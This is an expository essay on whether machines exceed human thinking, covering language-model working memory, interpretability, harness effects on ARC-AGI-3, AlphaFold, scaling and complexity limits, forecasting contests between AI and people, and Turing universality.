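More recent work finds that models still get worse as the text gets longer, even when they can do each part of the task separately. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes training a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on short versions of six tasks, then testing it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. When the model read everything itself, it often did very well on the short versions but improved much less on the long ones. When it learned to use stored text and separate model calls, its results on the long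 versions stayed close to those on the short ones.

Their explanation is that each call gets a piece of a familiar size, however long the whole text is. On some tasks, such as following links through a large network, the model could write one short program that worked at any length. On others, every entry needed some judgement, so the program had to keep calling a model. People handle a large pile of documents similarly, by dividing it up, making notes on each part and working from the notes.

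### What does a model have in mind?

Researchers have also given language models the working memory tests that psychologists use on people. In the n-back test, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. Dongyu Gong, Xingchen Wan and Dingmin Wang gave this test to ChatGPT in 2023 and found that its performance fell as n rose from one to three. They concluded that its working memory had a limit much like the human one. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis later found that models did badly at least partly because they misinterpreted the task or stopped following it. All the earlier letters were still in the context window, so the models hadn't lost them as a person would.

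Another approach is to look inside the model while it works. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how small changes at each layer affect the chance that the model will produce that word, then or later, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. The result was a direction in the model's vectors for each word. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's internal state that these directions describe.

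In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" appeared in the J-space at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word was in the text. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that required several silent steps. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't have to hold written steps internally, much like a person multiplying on paper.

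About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal state. Active directions can be related, so 25 of them don't amount to 25 separate ideas. For instance, after the model reads only the word "shark", the J-space already contains "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

To get a better count, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space contained only about six of the words read so far at once, with one or two in any single layer, and this number didn't rise as the list went on. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet, probably because it was representing the category as a whole. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals were mostly gone after a single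 colour.

This looks a lot like chunking, and six is close to the human figure. But a word that leaves the J-space is still in the context window, where attention can retrieve it, so the fairer comparison is with a person who has the list on the desk. The count also depends on the method of measurement, which treated a word as present if it was among the 25 strongest and could detect only concepts that fit into a single token.

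Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness helped to inspire the study, discuss these numbers in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They note that 25 is far above the three or four items usually found in people, but think that overlap between the words inflates it. They suggest that the J-space may be better understood as a single "state of mind". They also point out that the brain keeps a thought active by sending signals round in loops, while a forward pass goes in only one direction. The model did somewhat worse at arithmetic when it had to keep another concept in mind, but it isn't clear that its limits work like ours. The study gives no reason to think that a context window ten times longer would let a model relate ten times as many ideas.

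### Machines depend on memory aids too

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize tested OpenAI's flagship model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task, and it controls what the model sees at each move. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward the notes it chose to write. The other harness used OpenAI's own system, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history so that it still fits.

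| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when the setting is the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to the last row. Astra scored 34 points higher with the better memory system and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

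OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness preserved its reasoning and summarised old moves. Previously, the harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and a few brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores suggest, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

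The roughly 500 members of the public who tried the games had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so it would be unfair to conclude that Astra needs an aid that people can do without. Someone who forgot every plan after each move would also have to rely on notes, and would probably play badly. The results show how much a model of this kind depends on the software around it to store and return its thoughts.

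With that help, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The people played unaided, so the comparison doesn't show how someone with a notebook and a computer would have done.

Astra also made some of its own tools. Its notes used a dense shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for where the player stood and whether it was carrying anything. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote three programs for a maze game with guards: one to find a route, one to handle combat and one to predict where the patrols would go.

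### Did AlphaFold succeed by relating more variables?

Chollet claims that tools already give people a machine's advantages. Towell disagrees in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He argues that a notebook can store 500 variables but its owner can still relate only about seven at a time, so a pattern that exists only in all 500 together would stay invisible. The coin tosses show that this conclusion doesn't follow, since a person who knows what to check can confirm a rule about 500 coins by remembering one thing. Towell's main example is stronger, because for decades nobody knew what to check.

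The example is AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred, which folds so that distant parts of the chain touch. Biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the final shape from the order of the amino acids. In a blind test in 2020, the second version of AlphaFold came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements for most proteins. Towell says that it succeeded by considering the whole network of interactions at once, and that the problem can't be split into small groups without losing what matters.

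AlphaFold splits the problem up heavily, so its design doesn't fit this description very well. It stores a vector for every pair of amino acids, which means 250,000 vectors for a chain of 500. To update the vector for one pair, it takes each possible third amino acid in turn and combines the vectors for the other two pairs in that group of three. This helps it find a physically possible shape, because the distances between any three points have to form a triangle. For a chain of 500, updating every vector once this way covers 125 million groups of three. The program repeats these updates in 48 successive blocks, then feeds the results back in and runs all the blocks again.

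So AlphaFold relates 500 things to one another by repeatedly working on two or three at a time. A person could follow any one of these steps, but at ten seconds for each group of three, a single update would take about 40 years. The limit on doing this by hand is therefore practical. Towell's argument depends on a limit that splitting up the problem could never overcome, and AlphaFold is poor evidence for such a limit.

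His argument about discovery is stronger. The doctor with 500 measurements could use a program because she could tell it what to look for. Nobody could write down the full rule for predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids, so AlphaFold had to learn it by adjusting millions of weights. People can read those weights, but so far nobody has turned them into a short explanation of how proteins fold.

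AlphaFold could learn the rule only because people had collected the examples. Its training data included about 170,000 known protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been adding to since 1971. A single structure could take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold also used large collections of related proteins from different species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often comes with a change in the other, so positions that vary together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. Biologists had already written programs that used this pattern. AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related proteins to compare.

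Without this data, even a machine with an enormous working memory would have had very little to relate. But the earlier programs had much of the same data, relied more on evidence about separate pairs, and made clearly worse predictions, so combining evidence across the whole chain probably helped. It is hard to know how much it helped, because AlphaFold also had better training methods, more computing power and a design that people had built around the geometry of proteins.

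## What do more speed and computing power gain, and where do they stop helping?

AlphaFold takes minutes to do a calculation that would take a person with a pencil thousands of years, so speed accounts for much of its advantage over a patient human. Extra computing power can also run more copies of a thinker or search the possibilities more deeply.

A chess player who thinks ten times faster finishes the same analysis in a tenth of the time. Ten copies of the player can study ten candidate moves at once, but they can't speed up the analysis of a line of play in which each move depends on the one before. With about thirty legal moves in each position, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by thirty, so a million times more computing lets a program see only about four moves further.

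### Why a processor's clock is a poor guide

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that a neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor's clock ticks about two billion times. This ten-million-fold difference doesn't measure relative thinking speed, because a tick and a firing do different amounts of work. A simple processor might add two numbers in one tick. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and billions of neurons do this at once.

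In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people recognise a picture in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row. The brain must therefore do most of the work in parallel.

A language model also takes many clock ticks to produce each token, a small piece of text. At 100 tokens a second, each one takes a hundredth of a second, or about 20 million ticks of a two-gigahertz clock. At three-quarters of a word per token, the model produces 75 words a second, roughly thirty times as fast as a person talks. This compares only how fast they produce words, and the model may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

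Comparing how long a person and a machine take to do the same job equally well is much more useful than the figure of ten million. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that a language model can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. If his week has 40 working hours, the model is 80 times as fast. This is one person's estimate for one kind of work.

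### What copies add

In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith calls copying the most obvious advantage of machine intelligence. The supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, but a company can run more AI agents by building more data centres. He compares this to finding a way to manufacture land in the middle of a city.

Running more copies of a model helps most when a job splits into separate parts, or when right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a language model try repeatedly to fix faults in real software. A single attempt at each fault fixed 15.9 per cent of them. With 250 attempts at each, at least one worked for 56 per cent of the faults, and automatic tests could pick out a successful one.

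That is a large gain, but much smaller than independent attempts would give. If each attempt had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given fault, 27 attempts would fix 99 per cent of them. Instead, the model kept failing on the same hard faults, as copies of one system tend to do.

The same problem limits averaging, which is the usual way to combine answers when nobody can check them immediately. Suppose each copy's estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

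ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Adding more copies shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.8, even infinitely many copies would reduce the typical error by only about 11 per cent. A group of people with different training and sources may gain more from averaging than a much larger group of identical machines.

### The price of the next gain

Developers can also use more computing on a single problem, usually by letting a model reason for longer or try several answers. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The model scored 75.7 per cent at the lower computing limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing, a gain of about 12 percentage points from more than seven doublings.

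Better models have since made such scores much cheaper. ARC Prize estimated that the larger o3 run cost $4,500 per puzzle. A year later it reported a score of 90.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 per puzzle. Running the old model on faster chips would have saved far less.

In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found steadier returns when they had models attack simulated computer networks. The models' progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the researchers saw no levelling off.

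When returns are logarithmic, every tenfold increase in total spending buys the same improvement, so each one costs nine times as much as everything spent before it. Whether the improvement is worth the money depends on the job. Even a rise in the success rate from 98 to 99 per cent halves the number of failures.

More reasoning doesn't always help, either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. On ARC-AGI-3, a better way of keeping notes helped GPT-6 Astra more than the maximum amount of reasoning did.

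### When each variable doubles the work

Some problems grow so fast that no realistic amount of computing power can keep up. Suppose a program can find the best combination of on/off switches only by trying them all. With 40 switches there are about a trillion combinations, which take a little over 30 hours to try at ten million a second. Each additional switch doubles the time. A computer a million times faster could handle 60 switches in about the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

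| How the work grows with the size of the problem, n | What a millionfold increase in computing allows |
|---|---|
| n | A problem a million times larger |
| n² | A problem 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | A problem 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | About 20 more variables |

The computer scientist Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², and that a team of intelligence 1 has built an AI of intelligence 2. Naam argued that the AI, with twice the team's capacity, could by itself design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4. This is only 70 per cent of its own level, so the improvement would stop. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but nobody knows whether the difficulty of designing minds scales this way.

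The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that such limits rarely matter in practice. Most proofs that a problem is hard concern the worst case, and apply to methods that must give an exact answer for every input. People with real problems can usually accept an approximate answer or a method that fails on some inputs. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and every known exact method is impractically slow on some large lists. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, and they have also found the shortest route for one list of 85,900 cities.

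Changing a problem can also make it easier. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which don't need to see as well as people if the owner paints lines on the floor. Complexity theory also ignores how fast a thinker takes each step, so two thinkers can differ greatly in ability even when a problem's difficulty rises equally steeply for both. Chess gets exponentially harder with every move of lookahead, but computers long ago became much better at it than people.

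This is a good answer to the claim that complexity theory rules out superhuman machines, but the theory can still help us judge which problems will stay hard. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* suggests looking at how hard it is to find an approximate answer in a typical case, which seems the right test.

Encryption passes that test easily. A modern key might have 128 binary digits, a nearly correct key is useless, and designers try to make every key equally hard to find. A computer a million times faster would offset only 20 of those 128 digits. But intelligence agencies still read encrypted messages without breaking the mathematics, by stealing keys, tampering with computers during delivery or exploiting faulty software. A more capable machine might get around many other barriers in the same way, though only where a way around exists.

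### The steps that stay slow

Suppose engineers spend nine months designing a battery and one month charging and discharging it to see how long it lasts. If a machine did all the design work instantly, the project would still take a month. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point about programs that run partly in parallel. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

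1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.9, a tenfold speed-up of the design work makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and a hundredfold speed-up makes it 9.2 times as fast. A millionfold speed-up makes it just under ten times as fast, and further speed-ups add almost nothing.

The formula treats the slow part as fixed, but good thinking can sometimes shrink it. If one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, a laboratory that tests them one at a time might need 1,023 tests. It could instead mix part of each sample from half the group and test the mixture, which shows which half contains the virus. Repeating this with the half that contains it finds the sample in ten tests.

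This kind of planning reduces the number of experiments but not how long each one takes. A drug trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the later result. To learn whether the sign is reliable, they usually have to wait for the later results at least once. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist would therefore spend most of its time waiting, and its advantage would depend on how many experiments it could run at once.

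### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If an error e₀ in today's measurements doubles every T days, then after t days it has grown to

e₀ × 2^(t/T).

Measuring a thousand times more accurately makes the initial error, e₀, a thousand times smaller. Since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, this keeps the forecast useful for only about ten more doubling times.

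For the weather, even this is probably too generous. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales. A mistake about a gust soon becomes a mistake about a cloud, then more slowly one about a storm, and more slowly still one about the weather over a continent. In a standard model of turbulence, each time the scale halves, the time an error needs to spread to the next scale up falls to 0.63 of what it was. The total time therefore adds up to

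1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 2.7

times the last and slowest stage. If that stage took five days, the forecast would fail after about 13 or 14 days, however small the eddies that people managed to measure. Measuring ever smaller eddies adds ever less time, so the horizon is finite. Nobody has proved this from the exact equations of fluid motion, but detailed simulations support it. In one study from 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that a tenfold reduction in today's measurement errors would extend useful daily forecasts by up to five days, to a limit of about two weeks.

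AI models have improved weather forecasts and greatly reduced the computing power needed to make them, but they have not clearly moved this limit. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures of accuracy. GenCast produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip.

In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting weather given to GraphCast, another DeepMind model, until its forecasts matched what later happened. The model then stayed accurate for more than 30 days, and they concluded that the two-week limit may be wrong. But making these adjustments requires already knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting points to a different model, its errors fell by at most 21 per cent, compared with an average of 86 per cent at ten days for GraphCast. Much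 of the improvement therefore seems to have come from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

Such models may also overstate how predictable the weather is, because they may miss the butterfly effect. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that a similar AI model didn't reproduce this very fast early growth of tiny errors.

### Error that no reasoner can remove

Even outside chaotic systems, a forecaster can reason perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose the available information gives an event a 70 per cent chance. Forecasters often measure errors with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

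(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's own error. The second is the irreducible error, which remains however well the forecaster uses the information. With p = 0.7, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. Telling these two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence takes about 340 independent questions, because luck affects each result much more than skill does.

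The irreducible part is fixed only for a given set of information, so new data can reduce it. Suppose a new poll shows that half of these 70 per cent cases are really 90 per cent cases and the other half are 50 per cent cases. A perfect forecaster's average score then falls from 0.21 to 0.17, which more thinking about the old data could not have achieved.

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion, thinks this is the main reason why very capable AI has changed the world less than people expected. He argues that people know only scattered facts and use reasoning to fill the gaps. Reasoning goes very far in mathematics and programming, because the rules are known and answers are easy to check. In most other matters, he says, "The limit is contact with reality", because better reasoning does not produce new facts.

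Sosin is right that facts have to come from somewhere, but people have not yet learned everything they can from the facts they have. The network that could tell men's eyes from women's used information in retinal photographs that specialists had missed, and AlphaFold also learned a great deal from existing data. When people are stuck, they may have exhausted the data or missed something in it, and they may be unable to tell which until someone does better.

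Machines can also gather more data about the world than people do. Smith imagines a company that refines rare earths and fills its plant with sensors. AI could combine the readings and suggest small changes to the process, some of which would work. He points out that this would take only the ability to handle a lot of data quickly, not great intelligence. The refinery would still have to try each change and wait for the result.

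### Have machines passed human forecasters?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that people are already close to the irreducible error in these forecasts.

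But others soon forecast, in *AI and Its Consequences*, a 60 per cent chance that AI would meaningfully beat most trained people at this task by the end of November 2026, if the people worked without AI.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events, and the cup is an open contest with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. The contest included questions about the price of Brent crude oil, whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple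 of thousand dollars on it.

The cup is a weak test of the prediction. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, its questions close within about four months, and only some of them are geopolitical. Many entrants also answer few questions, so a high rank is easier to get than it sounds. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the spring cup, in the top 3 per cent of 1,130 people, but it was also 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

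Metaculus runs a stricter contest between bots and its Pro Forecasters, who are chosen for their track records. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027. That spring, ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. The questions covered politics, science and sport, as well as how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

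This contest scores a yes-or-no question by dividing the probability the bots gave the true outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by 100. In the spring of 2025 the bots averaged −20, roughly what they would get by giving 57 per cent to outcomes to which the Pros gave 70. Metaculus found that in the spring of 2026 they averaged −1.25, which corresponds to 69 per cent against 70. The uncertainty range for that average was −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been better. The Pros did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won.

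The next round was closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average as −0.26, which could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Adding more bots did not improve the team's score. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. The bots were not copies of one another, and most of those added later were weaker. But in the spring, teams of two to ten good bots all did about equally well, which suggests that adding more bots of similar quality quickly stops helping.

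ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with them. Some of the benchmark's questions are about data series such as share prices, while others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

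Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the matter, but the institute also acknowledges that the old baseline grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that one earlier model almost exactly repeated the market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994, and a system that copies the market can look like an expert without any judgement of its own.

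*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the market questions and found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench clearly beat the market price it had been given. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so this objection weakens the human score as much as the machines'. People have beaten a market elsewhere, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On the day before the US Senate elections of November 2026, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 across 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Those figures assumed a result in Alaska that was not yet final. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, and no AI took part.

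Nothing so far has disproved Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded. None of these contests shows AI meaningfully outperforming trained people working as a team, and few of the questions were about elections or wars. But the prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025, when the Pros won easily.

Their explanation has less support. If people were already near the irreducible error, good forecasters should all do about equally well, but they don't. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The near tie between bots and Pros may mean that both have reached a limit, or that the bots are overtaking the Pros. Averaging the two teams' forecasts could test this. If the average were clearly more accurate than either team's forecasts,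 neither team could have been at the limit.

Speed has already lowered the price of forecasting. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Developers can also give a bot only the information that was available before a past event, see how well it predicts the outcome, change its instructions and try again. People can't practice this way on an election whose result they remember. Human forecasters now use AI for research, so contests between people and machines increasingly compare an AI with people who use AI.

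AI forecasts over several years remain almost untested because capable AI forecasters are too new. Another gap is whether AI can predict what a decision would cause, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a way to study it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, because they can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on. They can also replay the same position a thousand times and count how often each outcome occurs, which would let them measure a forecaster's own error separately from the error that nobody could avoid. They couldn't do this with a real election, which happens only once, so nobody can see whether a 70 per cent forecast was the best one possible.

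## Can people with tools match a machine?

The doctor with 500 measurements could think about only four at a time, but her program could check all 2.57 billion combinations of four in about four minutes. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, François Chollet agrees that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but calls these "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

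### How much better could a mind be?

Chollet's point about tools would not show that people can match machines if machines were also far better thinkers, even without any advantage in speed or memory. He argues that they can't be, because intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimal bound. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence roughly as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, and efficiency can't rise forever. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work hardly changes it.

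Some problems have a limit that even the cleverest planner cannot beat. A laboratory looking for one infected blood sample among 1,024 could find it in ten pooled tests. Each test has two possible results, so nine tests can distinguish only 512 cases, too few to guarantee an answer. A planner who needed twelve tests would already be close to the best possible.

Nobody can do this calculation for science as a whole, because nobody has a list of the possible answers. Chollet accepts that clever individuals are not quite at the bound, but the remaining distance could be small or large. Noah Smith had made a similar suggestion a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person on where to get lunch, and perhaps nobody could be much better than that at choosing lunch. That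 may be true, but Tao's ability shows that a mind can be far better than most people's at mathematics.

### Ability that grows with technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from history. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that biology does not fix human ability. People today differ little in body and brain from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. They say modern humans are in a sense already superintelligent compared with people before technology. A chart that shows AI passing a fixed human level would therefore be misleading, since people can use the AI to raise their own abilities.

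The blogger Scott Alexander objected that people evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they meant people with tools and training. Forecasters improve with better polls, better training and research that uses AI. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computing, so a trained team with simple tools can get close to the highest accuracy possible. The recent near ties between bots and expert forecasters are consistent with this claim but don't establish it.

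Chollet, as Smith reads him, claims that groups of people with the computers they had before AI can come close to AI in science. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more modest claim. They compare AI with people who also have AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent. Their claim is easier to defend, because someone who has the AI can copy its answer. A 2026 LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, calls it approximately "true by construction", since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person's tools. That would be right if people always knew when to accept the AI's answer and when to overrule it, but in experiments they often don't.

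### The argument from universality

The best reason to think that tools remove every ceiling in principle comes from Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers*. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations, and Turing asked what such a person does. They look at a few symbols on squared paper, and their next action depends only on those symbols and on their state of mind, which is one of a limited number. They may write or erase a symbol, look at a nearby square and enter a new state of mind. Turing's machine does the same, with a table of rules governing its states.

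He also explained how the person could work without remembering anything between steps. After each step, they could write a note about what to do next, then leave and forget the work. Anyone who found the note could carry on. So even an enormous calculation needs only enough working memory for a single step.

Turing then showed that one machine with a fixed table of rules can imitate any other machine if its tape holds a description of that machine. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky designed such a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table has at most 28 rules. Someone who can follow 28 simple rules can therefore run any program, given enough time and paper.

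A person could do all the arithmetic of today's language models with pencil and paper, but at one multiplication a second, producing a single token from a model with eight billion weights would take about 250 years.

A program with 10¹⁵ steps would take a person about 32 million years at the same rate, without sleep. A modern AI chip can do that many simple operations in about a second. If the work divided perfectly, all eight billion people on Earth could finish it together in about 35 hours, but if each step depended on the result of the one before, extra people would not help.

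People also make mistakes. Someone who made one error in every million steps would make a billion over the whole task. If errors were independent, doing each step five times and taking the majority answer would leave about a 1 per cent chance that any error survived, but the work would take 160 million years instead of 32 million.

The argument therefore refutes the strong claim that some results are out of reach for people, at least for anything a machine works out by following a program. A person with the same program and data could produce the same output, though they might not understand it. The 32 million years are still a firm practical limit for a person with only paper, but a person with a computer can get past it by having the computer run the program.

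All this assumes that somebody has the program. If people can check the answers to a problem, they could in principle list all possible programs in order of length, run each for a few steps at a time and test the outputs. They would eventually find a program that works, if one exists. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 binary digits, so this search is impractical even for a computer. Most of what people and machines achieve depends on finding good methods without trying every possibility, and we can't infer from universality which will be better at that.

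### What still has to pass through people

A person with tools can run 10¹⁵ steps in a moment, but has to decide what to run and read the results. Suppose the doctor's program reports every set of four measurements that matches a disease so closely that chance would produce such a match only once in a million sets. Among 2.57 billion sets, chance alone would produce about 2,570 matches. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take her about 430 hours, or nearly eleven weeks of full-time work.

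She could write a second program that tests the same sets on new patients. Nearly all the chance matches would fail, and she could spend her time on the real ones. This works when she can state what makes a match worth keeping, but some decisions take judgement that she can't turn into rules, such as whether a pattern makes medical sense or merely reflects how the hospital keeps its records. She then has to read those matches herself, which limits the speed of the whole search. An AI with the same judgement wouldn't be limited by her reading speed. If she used that AI, she would no longer be an example of what people can do with ordinary tools.

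Smith replies to Chollet that people in a team must first notice a pattern and then explain it to one another, which is slow. At 150 words a minute, reading out the 750,000 words that fit in a million-token context window would take more than 80 hours. So colleagues give each other summaries, and Smith argues that these lose patterns spread over a vast number of small details. Larger teams also have many more conversations to keep up, since ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950. A single AI could work on such a pattern without breaking it into pieces. This would matter a great deal if, as Smith suspects, many regularities in nature and society are too complex to explain in words.

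One of his own examples supports Chollet's side. The German company Zeiss makes such smooth mirrors for chip-making machines that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody, even at Zeiss, can explain exactly how the company makes them so smooth, because the skill consists of countless small tricks that different employees know, often without realising it. A group of people can therefore use a pattern that none of them could describe. They don't have to put everything into words, because they can also pass the half-finished mirror to the next person. But such skills build up slowly, and a rival can't simply copy them.

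AI systems have a similar problem. In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's experiments, the systems that handled long texts best also split the text up and passed short answers between separate model calls. A machine that could relate everything in its context window at once would have the advantage Smith describes, but current language models can do this only partly.

### When the tool does most of the work

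A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user decides what to calculate and what the answer means. Someone who asks an AI to find a new treatment and then signs the report has contributed much less, and it seems odd to credit the result to "a person with a tool". Under Chalmers's convention, the person and the AI together would count as a machine.

A more useful question is how much worse the result would be without each partner. Suppose a person and an AI together answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, while the AI alone gets 88 and the person alone gets 50. Removing the person lowers the score by two points, and removing the AI lowers it by forty. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such figures and still say that the person is in charge, since they expect human work to consist more and more of directing and overseeing AI. Who is in charge may well be the more important question for society,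 but the argument about human limits is about how good the answers can be, and a person can be in charge of an answer without improving it.

Chess shows how much a person's contribution can shrink. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could use a chess program and a database of earlier games. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month before. The programs helped both players avoid tactical mistakes, which seems to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

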